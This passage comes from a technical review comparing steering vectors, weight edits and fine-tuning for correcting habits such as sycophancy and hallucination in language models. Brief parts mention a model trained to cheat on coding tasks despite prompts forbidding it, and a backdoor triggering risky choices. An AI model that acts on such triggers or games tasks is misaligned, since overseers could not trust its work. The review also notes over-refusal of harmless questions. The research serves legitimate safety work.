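with the KL divergence measured on the unrelated question. The constant *c* sets how much success on the edit counts relative to leaving everything else alone. Training takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters, and each edit afterwards is quick.

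### From facts to habits

These methods were built for facts, and their mathematics relies on two properties that a habit such as flattery lacks. A fact has a subject, and the last token of the subject's name supplies the key. Flattery can appear in an answer about anything, so no single token identifies it. A fact also has one correct completion, such as "baseball", to use as the target when searching for a value, whereas a flattering answer has many acceptable replacements.

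The old and new keys also overlap when the edit targets a habit that appears in ordinary conversation, because ordinary text uses those keys all the time. An edit to Michael Jordan's key can be strong without disturbing much, since few texts mention him. For the habit, MEMIT's formula would make only a small part of the change, as in the one-number example with old keys adding up to 3. AlphaEdit would make none of it wherever the keys lie entirely among those that *P* protects. MEND is more flexible because its loss can use any desired text as the answer, but the developer would need practice edits that show which other prompts should lose the habit and which should be unaffected.

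Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, get around the missing subject by starting from a steering vector. They let the model answer a set of prompts, sort the answers by whether they show the wanted behavior, and take the difference of means of the attention and MLP outputs at each layer. They then edit each attention head and each MLP neuron separately. If *W* is the matrix through which one of these components writes to the residual stream, and *d* is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the edit is

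Δ = λ*dk*ᵀ

The vector *d* determines what the edit adds, the vector *k*, also of length 1, determines which inputs trigger it, and λ sets its strength. Sun and colleagues show that the best *k* lies along *W*ᵀ*d*, which makes the edit largest on the inputs where the component's output along *d* is already largest. With this *k*, the edit becomes a multiple of *dd*ᵀ*W*, the same matrix that embedded projection subtracts. Steer2Edit is therefore embedded steering with a separate strength for every component.

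To set the strengths, the method computes a score *g* for each component, the cosine of the angle between *d* and the component's average output. A score near 1 means that the component usually promotes the behavior, and a score near −1 means that it usually opposes it. The strength is then

λ = sign(*g*) × max(|*g*| − *ρα*, 0) / (*ρ*(1 − *α*))

The developer chooses *ρ*, which limits the total amount of editing, and *α*, which controls how many components the method leaves untouched. With *ρ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.4, a component with a score of 0.5 gets a strength of 1, and one with a score of −0.3 gets about −0.33. A component with a score of 0.1 is below the 0.2 threshold, so it gets no edit.

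For refusing harmful requests and for truthfulness, the best settings changed a small number of attention heads. For shortening a model's reasoning, they changed many MLP neurons across many layers, and two methods that steered at a single layer barely shortened the reasoning. A patch that fails at one layer may therefore use the right direction but apply it in too few places. Sun and colleagues also report that their method balanced the target behavior with other abilities better than three steering methods did.

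### Correcting the same fault by fine-tuning

To remove flattery by SFT, a developer collects prompts that tend to produce it and trains the model on answers that don't flatter. The developer usually adds ordinary prompts with good answers so that the model doesn't forget how to handle them. The developer doesn't have to choose a direction, a layer or a strength, because training adjusts every weight in whatever way lowers the loss.

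LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, so for an input *z* it adds *BAz* to the matrix's output. At rank 1, *A* is a single row and *B* is a single column, so *Az* is one number computed from the input, and the model adds *B* multiplied by that number. If *A* is (0.6, 0.8), *B* is (−0.6, −0.8), and LoRA acts directly on the activation, the result is the projection from the earlier example, which corrects the faulty activation and leaves the healthy one unchanged.

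But *A* and *B* don't have to lie along the same direction. Training could find an *A* that responds when the user has just stated an opinion and a *B* that makes the answer less agreeable, so that the model agrees less after an opinion and otherwise behaves as before. A fixed steering vector would make it less agreeable everywhere, including when a user asks whether 7 is prime. Higher ranks allow several such rules, and full fine-tuning allows more.

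This flexibility may bring only a small benefit. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a model's full weights, LoRA matrices or one fixed vector per layer. The vectors improved performance about as much as full training in nearly every combination of model and dataset. Where they fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap, which is consistent with the rest of the improvement requiring changes that depend on the input. The models probably had most of the required skill already, and a fixed vector may be enough to bring out an existing skill even if it couldn't teach a new one.

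### How closely steering can match fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues worked out when a change to activations has the same effect as a change to weights. In a simple MLP, the output is *W*₂φ(*W*₁*h*), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry. Suppose someone adds a small vector *s* to *h* before the MLP. To a first approximation, the output changes by

*W*₂*DW*₁*s*

where *D* is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of φ at each entry. If a developer instead fine-tunes the two matrices by small amounts Δ*W*₁ and Δ*W*₂, the output changes by approximately

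*W*₂*D*(Δ*W*₁*h*) + Δ*W*₂φ(*W*₁*h*)

The first parts of the two expressions agree if *W*₁*s* = Δ*W*₁*h*. Because *h* varies with the input, the steering vector *s* must vary too, and a fixed vector can match the fine-tuned model only on average. Steering before the MLP has no term matching the other part, which comes from Δ*W*₂, but steering after the MLP can supply one. Steering after the whole layer can also reproduce changes in attention.

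They therefore trained a small correction after every layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *BAh*

This correction has the same form as LoRA, except that *B* and *A* act on the residual stream instead of modifying a weight matrix. On six tests of reasoning and other skills, with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, its average accuracy was within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. AlpacaEval tests general instruction-following by comparing a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. With the correction, Llama-3.1-8B won 11.0% of these comparisons, versus 11.5% with full fine-tuning and 10.5% with LoRA.

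This result isn't evidence for ordinary steering patches, because the correction depends on the input and has to be trained on the same examples as fine-tuning. When Adila and colleagues instead trained a single fixed vector per layer, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. A patch built from contrasting prompts could fall further behind, because the difference of means usually does worse than a trained vector.

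The approximation also holds only for small changes, because it ignores terms that grow with the square of the change. A patch strong enough to suppress a persistent behavior may be outside that range. Adila and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks but did not try to remove a fault, and they did not study side effects or distribution shift in any depth. They also did not separate the benefit of steering after the whole layer from the benefit of steering at every layer.

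Even with full freedom to choose *B* and *A*, the two kinds of change are not interchangeable. Fine-tuning can alter a layer's computation but must pass the layer's input along unchanged. A linear correction after the layer acts on the sum of that input and the computed result, so it cannot treat them separately. Adila and colleagues therefore trained both together. At first the two components learned nearly the same thing, which wasted the extra capacity. When they were forced to write in perpendicular directions, the combination outperformed either component alone by up to 3.8%.

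### Fine-tunes that amount to one vector

LoRA can respond differently to different inputs, but after training its response sometimes varies little. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on tasks where narrow training has surprisingly broad effects. In one task, the model learned to pick the safer of two options in many invented scenarios, with neither option labelled as safer. Afterwards it could describe itself as cautious, although it was never asked to do so in training.

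The researchers applied LoRA to a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. LoRA added almost exactly the same direction at every token, in varying amounts, even in the unrelated passage. For the cautious model, the words most closely associated with that direction included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

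Wang and colleagues then replaced LoRA with a fixed vector. Vectors extracted from LoRA worked less reliably than LoRA itself, and the resulting behavior generalized less well to new questions. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on three of the four tasks. In two of those three, the model had to work out what a code name such as "City 12345" stood for, and the researchers added the vector only at the code name. By choosing where to add it, they supplied some of the dependence on input that LoRA would otherwise have had to learn.

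In the fourth task, a backdoor, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. A fixed vector, added at the last token whether or not the trigger was there, produced the right choice on nearly all new examples of the kind used in training. The same vector can affect the model's answer differently depending on the prompt because later layers process it together with the rest of the text. The researchers' preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that the model reacts to the trigger if there is one.

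Each of these tasks teaches one general idea, such as caution, which the model probably represented already. A habit of tone may be similar, but Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, found large differences between habits of style. They trained LoRA matrices that made three small models answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic, showy language. They then calculated how each layer's activations would change if the LoRA's strength rose slightly from zero. This change depended on the prompt, so they averaged it over many prompts to get a fixed vector. The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended style, averaged over the three models and over tests of each style alone and in combination.

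| Style | Fixed vector from LoRA | LoRA itself |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate analogies | 19.8 | 74.8 |
| Bullet points | 65.9 | 94.4 |
| Showy language | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| Average | 46.4 | 79.9 |

The comparison favors LoRA, which changed every layer while the vector acted at only one. The best of five other steering methods, also limited to one layer, averaged 30.3%. Even so, the vector came much closer to LoRA for showy language than for analogies. An analogy has to suit the question, so it may rely more on changes that vary with the prompt, which averaging removes. As a rough guide for developers choosing between steering and fine-tuning, the more a habit's form depends on the topic, the less likely a single vector is to reproduce what fine-tuning would do.

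### Steering during training

Developers can also steer a model while they fine-tune it and remove the vector afterwards. In preventative steering, the vector points toward the unwanted trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied how this works in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on answers written in an "evil" persona. During training, they added a multiple of a vector *v* to the output of layer 20 at every token. The vector *v* is the mean activation for evil answers minus the mean for non-evil answers.

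Adding an "evil" vector during training can keep a model from learning the trait, because training changes a model only where its predictions miss the examples. Suppose the examples require an activation of 3 along *v* and the model's own is 1. Ordinary training raises it by 2. If the added vector contributes 4, the total is 5, so training lowers the model's own activation by 2, to −1. Once the developer removes the vector, the model stays at −1, further from the trait than when it started.

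Grant and colleagues' measurements broadly fit this simplified picture. The gradient pushed activations toward the trait without the vector and away from it with the vector. The method also weakened the trait in models that already had it. A random vector of the same length barely helped, so the direction matters. But removing the part of the gradient along *v* weakened the protection without eliminating it, so something else also contributes. The vector can also interfere with learning harmless things from the same data. At the strength the researchers used, the model learned to write in capital letters only about half as well.

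Preventative steering would suit a case like OpenAI's goblins, where training examples for the next model contain a known habit and filtering might miss some of them. It requires a training run, so it can't help a developer who wants to correct a finished model without more training.

In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) steer a model during training to help it learn, but not at test time. For each training question, they compare the activations for the example answer with those for the model's own answer, then turn the model's activations slightly toward the example during supervised fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 64.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.8% with random vectors.

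Both methods steer the model toward the training examples, but one blocks learning and the other improves it. This may be because the vector accounts for the broad difference between the examples and the model's usual answers, so the weights learn only what remains. For evil answers, the broad difference is the trait itself, whereas for mathematics it may be mostly style, with the reasoning left for the weights to learn.

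Chen and colleagues also adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, all the attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The researchers restore a learning signal by adjusting the credit for wrong attempts, using a vector that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They found limits to both uses. The vectors could be unhelpful for writing code, and the layer that worked for Qwen models worked poorly for Llama. Adding the vector again at test time removed the gain, because training had made it unnecessary.

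An earlier hybrid trained the model to tolerate steering. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, called it KL-then-steer and tested it on Llama-2-chat-7B. At most training steps they built a steering vector for a randomly chosen concept, such as crime or anger, gave it a random strength, and applied it while the model read an ordinary question. They then trained LoRA matrices to make the steered model's predictions match those of the original model without steering, by minimizing

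KL(steered model being trained, original model)

They applied no vector at the remaining steps, so that the model would also keep working normally without one. After training, they steered the model toward refusing harmful requests.

This training taught the model to ignore the vectors mainly on text like the harmless questions it was trained on. The vector still strongly affected the model's responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks succeeded 44% less often than against the original model, while the score for helpfulness in conversation fell by only 1.5%. The same trained model also responded well to a vector against sycophancy, so one training run could prepare a model for patches against faults that nobody has found yet.

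### What each fix requires

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with prompting and several kinds of fine-tuning. It rates full fine-tuning as expensive, data-intensive and hard to reverse, and steering as easy to reverse. It does not rate weight editing. Developers create weight edits much as they create steering patches, but deploy them like fine-tuned weights. Access can settle the choice regardless of these differences, because customers of a closed model usually cannot steer it or edit its weights, but some providers let them fine-tune it.

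| | Steering patch | Weight edit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Contrasting examples, from a few dozen to a few thousand | For Steer2Edit, answers with and without the behavior; for MEMIT, the new facts and a large sample of ordinary text | Example answers, often thousands, or a way to score answers |
| Cost to make | Often minutes, plus a search for the layer and strength; more for a trained vector | A calculation on recorded activations; MEND first needs up to a day of training | A training run, which LoRA makes much cheaper |
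| Cost to run | Small, but the software must apply the patch every time | None | None, or a slowdown if LoRA stays separate |
| Reversibility | Switch it off | Restore the original weights or subtract a saved copy of the change | Restore the original weights, or remove LoRA if it is separate |
| Access required | The model's activations whenever it runs | The weights, and activations while calculating the edit | The weights and training software, or a provider's fine-tuning service |

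## What each fix costs in general ability

A fix can score well on its target and still ruin the model's general ability. Sun and colleagues found an example while testing variants of Steer2Edit, their method for turning steering vectors into weight edits. One variant edited every component instead of a selected few. On LLaMA-3-8B, it scored 58.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, compared with 53.1% for the standard method. But it scored 0% on commonsense questions, programming questions and school mathematics, where the standard method averaged 62.7%.

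### Success and damage on one curve

Increasing the strength of a steering patch makes it more effective but does more damage to the model's general ability. Sun and colleagues steered LLaMA-2-70B-Chat toward refusing harmful requests at several strengths. In the table, refusal is the percentage of jailbreak prompts the model refused, and ability is its average accuracy on the same three kinds of question.

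| Fix | Refusal | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 74.3 | 50.4 |
| Steering, strength 1.0 | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| Steering, strength 2.0 | 57.7 | 23.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |

Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 1.0 increased refusal by 4.6 points and reduced general ability by 2.3 points. Raising it further to 1.5 increased refusal by only 0.5 points and reduced ability by another 10.2. At 2.0, the model refused less often than it did without the patch.

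Plotting each pair of success and damage scores gives a trade-off curve. One fix dominates another if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. Steering at strength 1.0 dominates steering at 2.0. Steer2Edit doesn't dominate steering at 1.5, because its refusal rate was 17.6 points higher but it lost 2.2 more points of ability. The strength a researcher picks can decide which method looks better, so a fair comparison uses the whole curve.

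Geometry helps explain why strong steering does so much harm. Suppose two activations of length 10 are at right angles to each other and to a steering vector *d* of length 1. Adding 5*d* to both leaves them 78 degrees apart, so later layers can still distinguish them easily. Adding 30*d* leaves them only 26 degrees apart, because most of each activation is now the same vector, and the model has lost much of the difference between tokens. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes mathematically how strength changes next-token probabilities, and notes that developers still choose the strength by ad hoc tuning.

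That tuning can also make a patch look safer than it is. If a developer tries dozens of layers and strengths and reports the best result, some of the advantage is luck. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore selects the setting that changes behavior most within a fixed limit on lost ability, then freezes it and measures the behavior change and lost ability again on new data. The usable range depended on the behavior, direction, layer, model and limit, so finding a safe strength for one patch is little evidence that the same strength is safe for another.

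### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering compared

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models from Google, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the models bring each one into answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*C*), relevance to the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

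score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*), or 0 if any rating is 0

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but a fluent answer about bridges scores 0 if it ignores the question. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA 0.615, and the best steering method, which trains its vector, 0.543. Difference of means averaged 0.239. SFT averaged 0.676, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts. Increasing the steering strength made answers less relevant with every steering method.

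A harmonic mean of three ratings doesn't show whether a model has become worse at mathematics. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison but checks for a much wider range of damage. Its test suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including two kinds of prompt, LoRA and SFT as baselines, on the same two models. Of its 15 measures, one is for success and eleven are for side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, jailbreaks and needless refusals. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

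Yang and colleagues combined the side effects by dividing the loss on each of eleven measures by the range of its scale and averaging the results. A score of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their range. The steering method A-PSR adds a trained vector at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with a side-effect score of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger model, with a score of 0.12.

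No steering method, at any strength they tried, inserted concepts more effectively than a prompt without causing greater side effects. That comparison weighted the eleven measures equally. When they drew a million random sets of weights instead, the result held in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, those figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a method that beats prompting.

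The table compares prompting with LoRA, SFT and two steering methods on English prompts. Each number is the change from the model with no fix, on the 0-to-2 scale. SFT covers 13 concepts on the smaller model and 15 on the larger, and the other methods cover 50.

| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Fluency lost, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
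| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning also did worse than prompting. On the larger model, LoRA and SFT both gained less than the prompt and damaged relevance and fluency more. Whether steering does better than LoRA depends on how the developer makes the vector. The difference of means was worse than LoRA on all three measures on the larger model, whereas A-PSR gained far more than LoRA with about the same damage.

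SteerScope measures how well a method adds a concept, but a patch usually has to remove a habit. Some loss of relevance is part of SteerScope's task, because the training answers came from a language model told to bring in the concept even if the result was not fully coherent. Removing a habit, such as mentioning goblins, shouldn't make an answer less relevant. Prompting may also do better on SteerScope than it would in a repair. Models readily mention something on request, but the coding model that Zhao and colleagues trained to cheat cheated just as often when the prompt forbade it.

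Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't aimed at. On the smaller model, some vectors raised MMLU scores at low strength, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance could raise scores, the reversed vectors would have raised them too, so the steered concept and the ability probably share part of the model's internal representation. A patch against one habit may therefore help or harm a seemingly unrelated skill, depending on the patch's direction.

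### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

MMLU is a popular check for side effects because it takes little compute and is easy to score. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The steering vector in the table targets sycophancy. The prompt asks the model to put safety before helpfulness and gives two examples.

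| Model | Fix | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 8.18 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Steering | 1.74 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompt | 8.93 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.50 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering | 4.83 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 8.50 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 8.95 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Steering | 6.40 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt | 9.30 | 22.2 |

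Steering has little or no effect on MMLU scores and the prompt lowers them sharply, but on MT-Bench steering does more harm than the prompt. The prompt probably interfered with the format of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, since both Llama models fell below the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU also gives a steering patch little opportunity to do harm, because each answer is a single letter. In a long answer, the patch acts on hundreds of tokens, and each mistake becomes part of the text that follows. Scores that match to the last digit with and without steering suggest that the vector may not have reached the token that produced the letter.

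Another method in the same study, which changed activations by projection to reduce social bias, raised the 70-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 72.2% but cut its MT-Bench score from 8.95 to 1.81. Si and colleagues took most settings from earlier work, and some that suited older models failed on newer ones. The collapses therefore show what steering can do to a model it hasn't been tuned for, and are weaker evidence about a carefully tuned patch.

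Steering can also degrade the output of reasoning models. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), steering raised perplexity in 9 of 12 scenarios. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, it broke the output in almost every example for three of six behaviors: refusal, prompt injection and wealth-seeking.

### Hallucination and new facts

Side effects are hardest to avoid when the fault and a useful skill rely on the same tendency. For example, to learn facts from after its training cutoff, a model has to start stating things its earlier training didn't support, and it may learn to make things up as well.

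*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers generated 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, phrased each as 20 different question-and-answer conversations, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then asked about each fact in new words, scored hallucination from 0 to 100 on separate questions, and measured MMLU. To bring hallucination back to its original score of about 20, they compared steering the finished model at every layer with preventative steering during fine-tuning.

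| Version of the model | Strength | Accuracy on new facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 6 |
| Fine-tuned | – | 93 |
| Fine-tuned, then steered at inference | 2.0 | 37 |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79 |

Fine-tuning added 87 points. Inference-time steering preserved 31 of them (36%) and substantially lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering preserved 73 (84%) with no loss on MMLU. Both methods reduced hallucination to the same level. Inference-time steering likely did more damage because it suppressed uncertain statements in general, including the new facts, whereas training with preventative steering could adjust the weights to keep the facts despite the added vector.

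The post also reports fine-tuning the same model on data with nothing wrong with it: ordinary medical answers, and answers the model had written itself. The researchers used vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Preventative steering reduced the model's existing sycophancy and hallucination scores to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. This suggests that developers could repair a finished model without collecting corrected examples, by training it on its own answers while steering it toward the fault. But the researchers checked general ability only with MMLU, which can miss damage to long answers.

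### A weight edit and fine-tuning on the same examples

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same examples they used to find their steering vectors, keeping only those that showed the wanted behavior. Full fine-tuning made models refuse more jailbreaks, but it often made them refuse harmless questions too, and their general ability fell sharply, especially in Mistral 7B. It improved truthfulness modestly but noticeably reduced general ability. For shortening a model's reasoning, it did about as well as steering. LoRA at rank 1 changed little in any of the three settings.

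This is a hard test for fine-tuning because the training data leaves out the ordinary prompts that developers usually mix in. Training only on refusals does nothing to preserve a model's ability to answer harmless questions. The comparison therefore applies mainly to a developer who has a small, one-sided set of examples and no time to collect more.

On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Sun and colleagues also compared Steer2Edit with two methods that steer selected parts of the model. These were Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention and AUSteer, which rescales individual activation entries. The table gives two settings for each, one with the most refusals and one that balances refusals with ability.

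| Fix | Refusal (%) | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| Inference-time intervention, most refusals | 81.8 | 9.0 |
| Inference-time intervention, balanced | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| AUSteer, most refusals | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| AUSteer, balanced | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |

Steer2Edit outperforms both settings of inference-time intervention, but the model still lost about a fifth of its accuracy. AlphaEdit had almost no effect, which fits the way it protects ordinary inputs, but Sun and colleagues applied it to a single MLP, so the choice of layer may also be a reason.

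The loss of general ability also depends on which model labels the examples. For the truthfulness edit on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model had sorted 408 answers into true and false. Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort them again, and it agreed with the original labels on 83.8% of them. With every other setting the same, the new edit raised truthfulness from 40.3% to 50.6%, slightly less than the original edit's 53.1%. But average ability was 66.3%, compared with 62.7% for the original edit and 65.8% for the unedited model. Better labels may therefore be an easier way to limit damage than a new method, although this is one trial on one model.

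### Edits that accumulate

A company that keeps a model in service for years may correct it many times. Each weight edit stays in place, so the next one starts from matrices that have already been changed. Most of the evidence on repeated edits concerns editing facts one after another.

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested five pairings of a model and an editing method, using each method's published settings. After 1,000 edits, three of the five had fallen to chance on MMLU. All the usual editing checks still looked good, with a 100% success rate and unrelated facts apparently intact. Those checks cover only short factual answers, so they can't show whether the model has lost its other abilities.

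Even a good MMLU score can hide a loss. Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passages that contradicted facts it remembered and nobody had edited, then measured how strongly it preferred its own answer:

preference = log (probability of the remembered answer / probability of the passage's answer)

A model that uses evidence case by case will rely strongly on its memory for some facts and on the passage for others, so its measured preference between the two should vary widely. After 1,000 edits with carefully tuned LoRA, the MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places, but the spread of preferences had shrunk by 36%. MEMIT had a similar effect on the spread and also lowered MMLU from 62.75% to 60.50%. The problem therefore occurs with small trained fixes as well as calculated edits, and would matter for any product that looks up documents before answering.

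*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the larger collapses. A weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and has its own size. The largest parts support much of a model's general ability and are easily disturbed. As repeated edits gradually disrupted them, both general ability and the success of the edits declined. The paper's remedy, REVIVE, protects the largest parts from later edits, and it largely preserved general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

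Claims that an editing method avoids collapse need independent testing. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced MOSE, a method that preserved the abilities of LLaMA-3-8B through a long series of short factual edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with longer, free-form edits. Accuracy dropped substantially within 200 edits and was nearly zero by 500. With two other methods, AnyEdit and RECT, it was close to zero after 100. The tests had only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would still get many right. Scores near zero therefore suggest that the models had stopped giving usable answers. With the new method introduced in *ManiEdit*, accuracy stayed close to its original level after 500 edits, but other researchers have not yet tested that method in the same way.

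Changing a smaller, more specialized part of the model seems to help avoid collapse. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits only the stored embeddings for selected short sequences of words, and penalizes large changes to embeddings the model uses often. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its original average score on six general tasks, although one task declined more than the rest. This approach suits facts better than tone, which isn't tied to particular words.

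For a developer fixing one habit, the number of edits is a poor guide to how much general ability the model loses. A single Steer2Edit patch lowered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's ability by 7.5 points, while 1,000 MEMIT edits lowered the MMLU score of Anand's model by 2.25 points. The tests differ, but the larger drop from Steer2Edit makes sense because a change to general behavior affects far more inputs than a change to one fact.

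### Where steering costs less

Steering does best against fine-tuning when there is little training data. SteerScope's main results used 144 examples per concept. When Yang and colleagues used only 24, LoRA improved the larger Gemma model's overall score by 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the difference of means and 0.91 for A-PSR. On the smaller model, LoRA improved the score by 0.39 and the difference of means improved it by only 0.03, so a simple vector doesn't always beat LoRA, even with so few examples.

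Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, went down to 10 example answers per task. Their method, CLAS, first finds a direction *d* from up to 200 prompts with a yes-or-no label, which are much cheaper to collect than full answers. It then uses the 10 answers to learn how strongly to steer each activation:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c*ᵀ*h* + *b*)*d*

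Training adjusts only the vector *c* and the number *b*. The method has almost the same form as the rank-1 version of the correction that Adila and colleagues trained, *h* + *BAh*, except that *B* is fixed in advance as the steering vector. With half as much to learn, it can work with fewer examples. The table gives average accuracy on 10 tasks when the prompt doesn't ask for the behavior. The tasks include solving problems step by step, translating and using a showy vocabulary.

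| Model | Fixed-strength steering | LoRA, rank 1 | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 78.8 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 |

Rank-1 LoRA worked well here, though it had almost no effect for Sun and colleagues. The rank can't explain the difference, so their training settings or examples probably do. Fixed-strength steering scored below LoRA on every model, but the gap came mostly from complex tasks. For showy vocabulary, fixed-strength steering scored 81.8% and CLAS 77.0%, and for a positive tone the two were nearly equal. On step-by-step mathematics, CLAS scored 76% and fixed-strength steering 42%. Many unwanted habits involve tone or style, so a fixed vector may be enough for them.

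Hsu and colleagues also tested DSAS, the method from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues that steers only when a detector recognizes the fault. It did only about as well as steering at a fixed strength, despite its success against toxic language, because the two studies tested different things. DSAS is designed to leave harmless text alone, which brings little benefit when every prompt is supposed to produce the new behavior, as in Hsu and colleagues' test.

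The researchers measured damage by steering models toward one task and testing them on all 11. CLAS was consistently among the least harmful methods and avoided the severe losses that LoRA sometimes caused. General instruction-following barely changed regardless of the target task, but narrower skills sometimes declined considerably. A developer who tests a patch only with ordinary requests could therefore miss its worst side effects.

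The main difference between these results and the collapses that Si and colleagues found is how much the method adapts to the model. CLAS learns a separate strength for each layer and activation, and A-PSR also trains its vectors. The collapses came from methods that used fixed calculations with settings borrowed from other work. The results also depend on the baseline, since CLAS looks good compared with a LoRA trained on 10 answers, while A-PSR looks worse compared with a well-written prompt.

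Steering for a shorter time can also limit the damage. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B, an open model, toward refusing harmful requests, starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering only that token made the model begin with "Sorry" and finish the refusal without further steering. A short period of steering had most of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less harm to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Steering for longer added a little control but did more harm. Brief steering should work for habits that depend on how an answer begins, such as opening with flattery. It may not prevent habits that can appear in any paragraph, such as stray mentions of goblins, because the steering may have stopped by then.

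## What each fix does to related behavior and safety

A patch that leaves general ability intact can still change behavior related to the fault it corrects. A vector against needless refusals may also weaken refusals of harmful requests, and a vector against flattery may make the model disagree with users who are right. Researchers call this entanglement. A vector computed as a difference of means also captures whatever else separates the two sets of examples, so it usually affects behaviors related to the one it targets. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge do not measure these side effects.

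### How far a patch spreads

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce hallucination, reduce social bias or suppress refusals. They then ran 18 datasets covering nine areas of behavior and calculated

entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

over the datasets outside the area they were steering. Squaring the changes keeps gains and losses from canceling out, so the measure counts any unintended change, good or bad.

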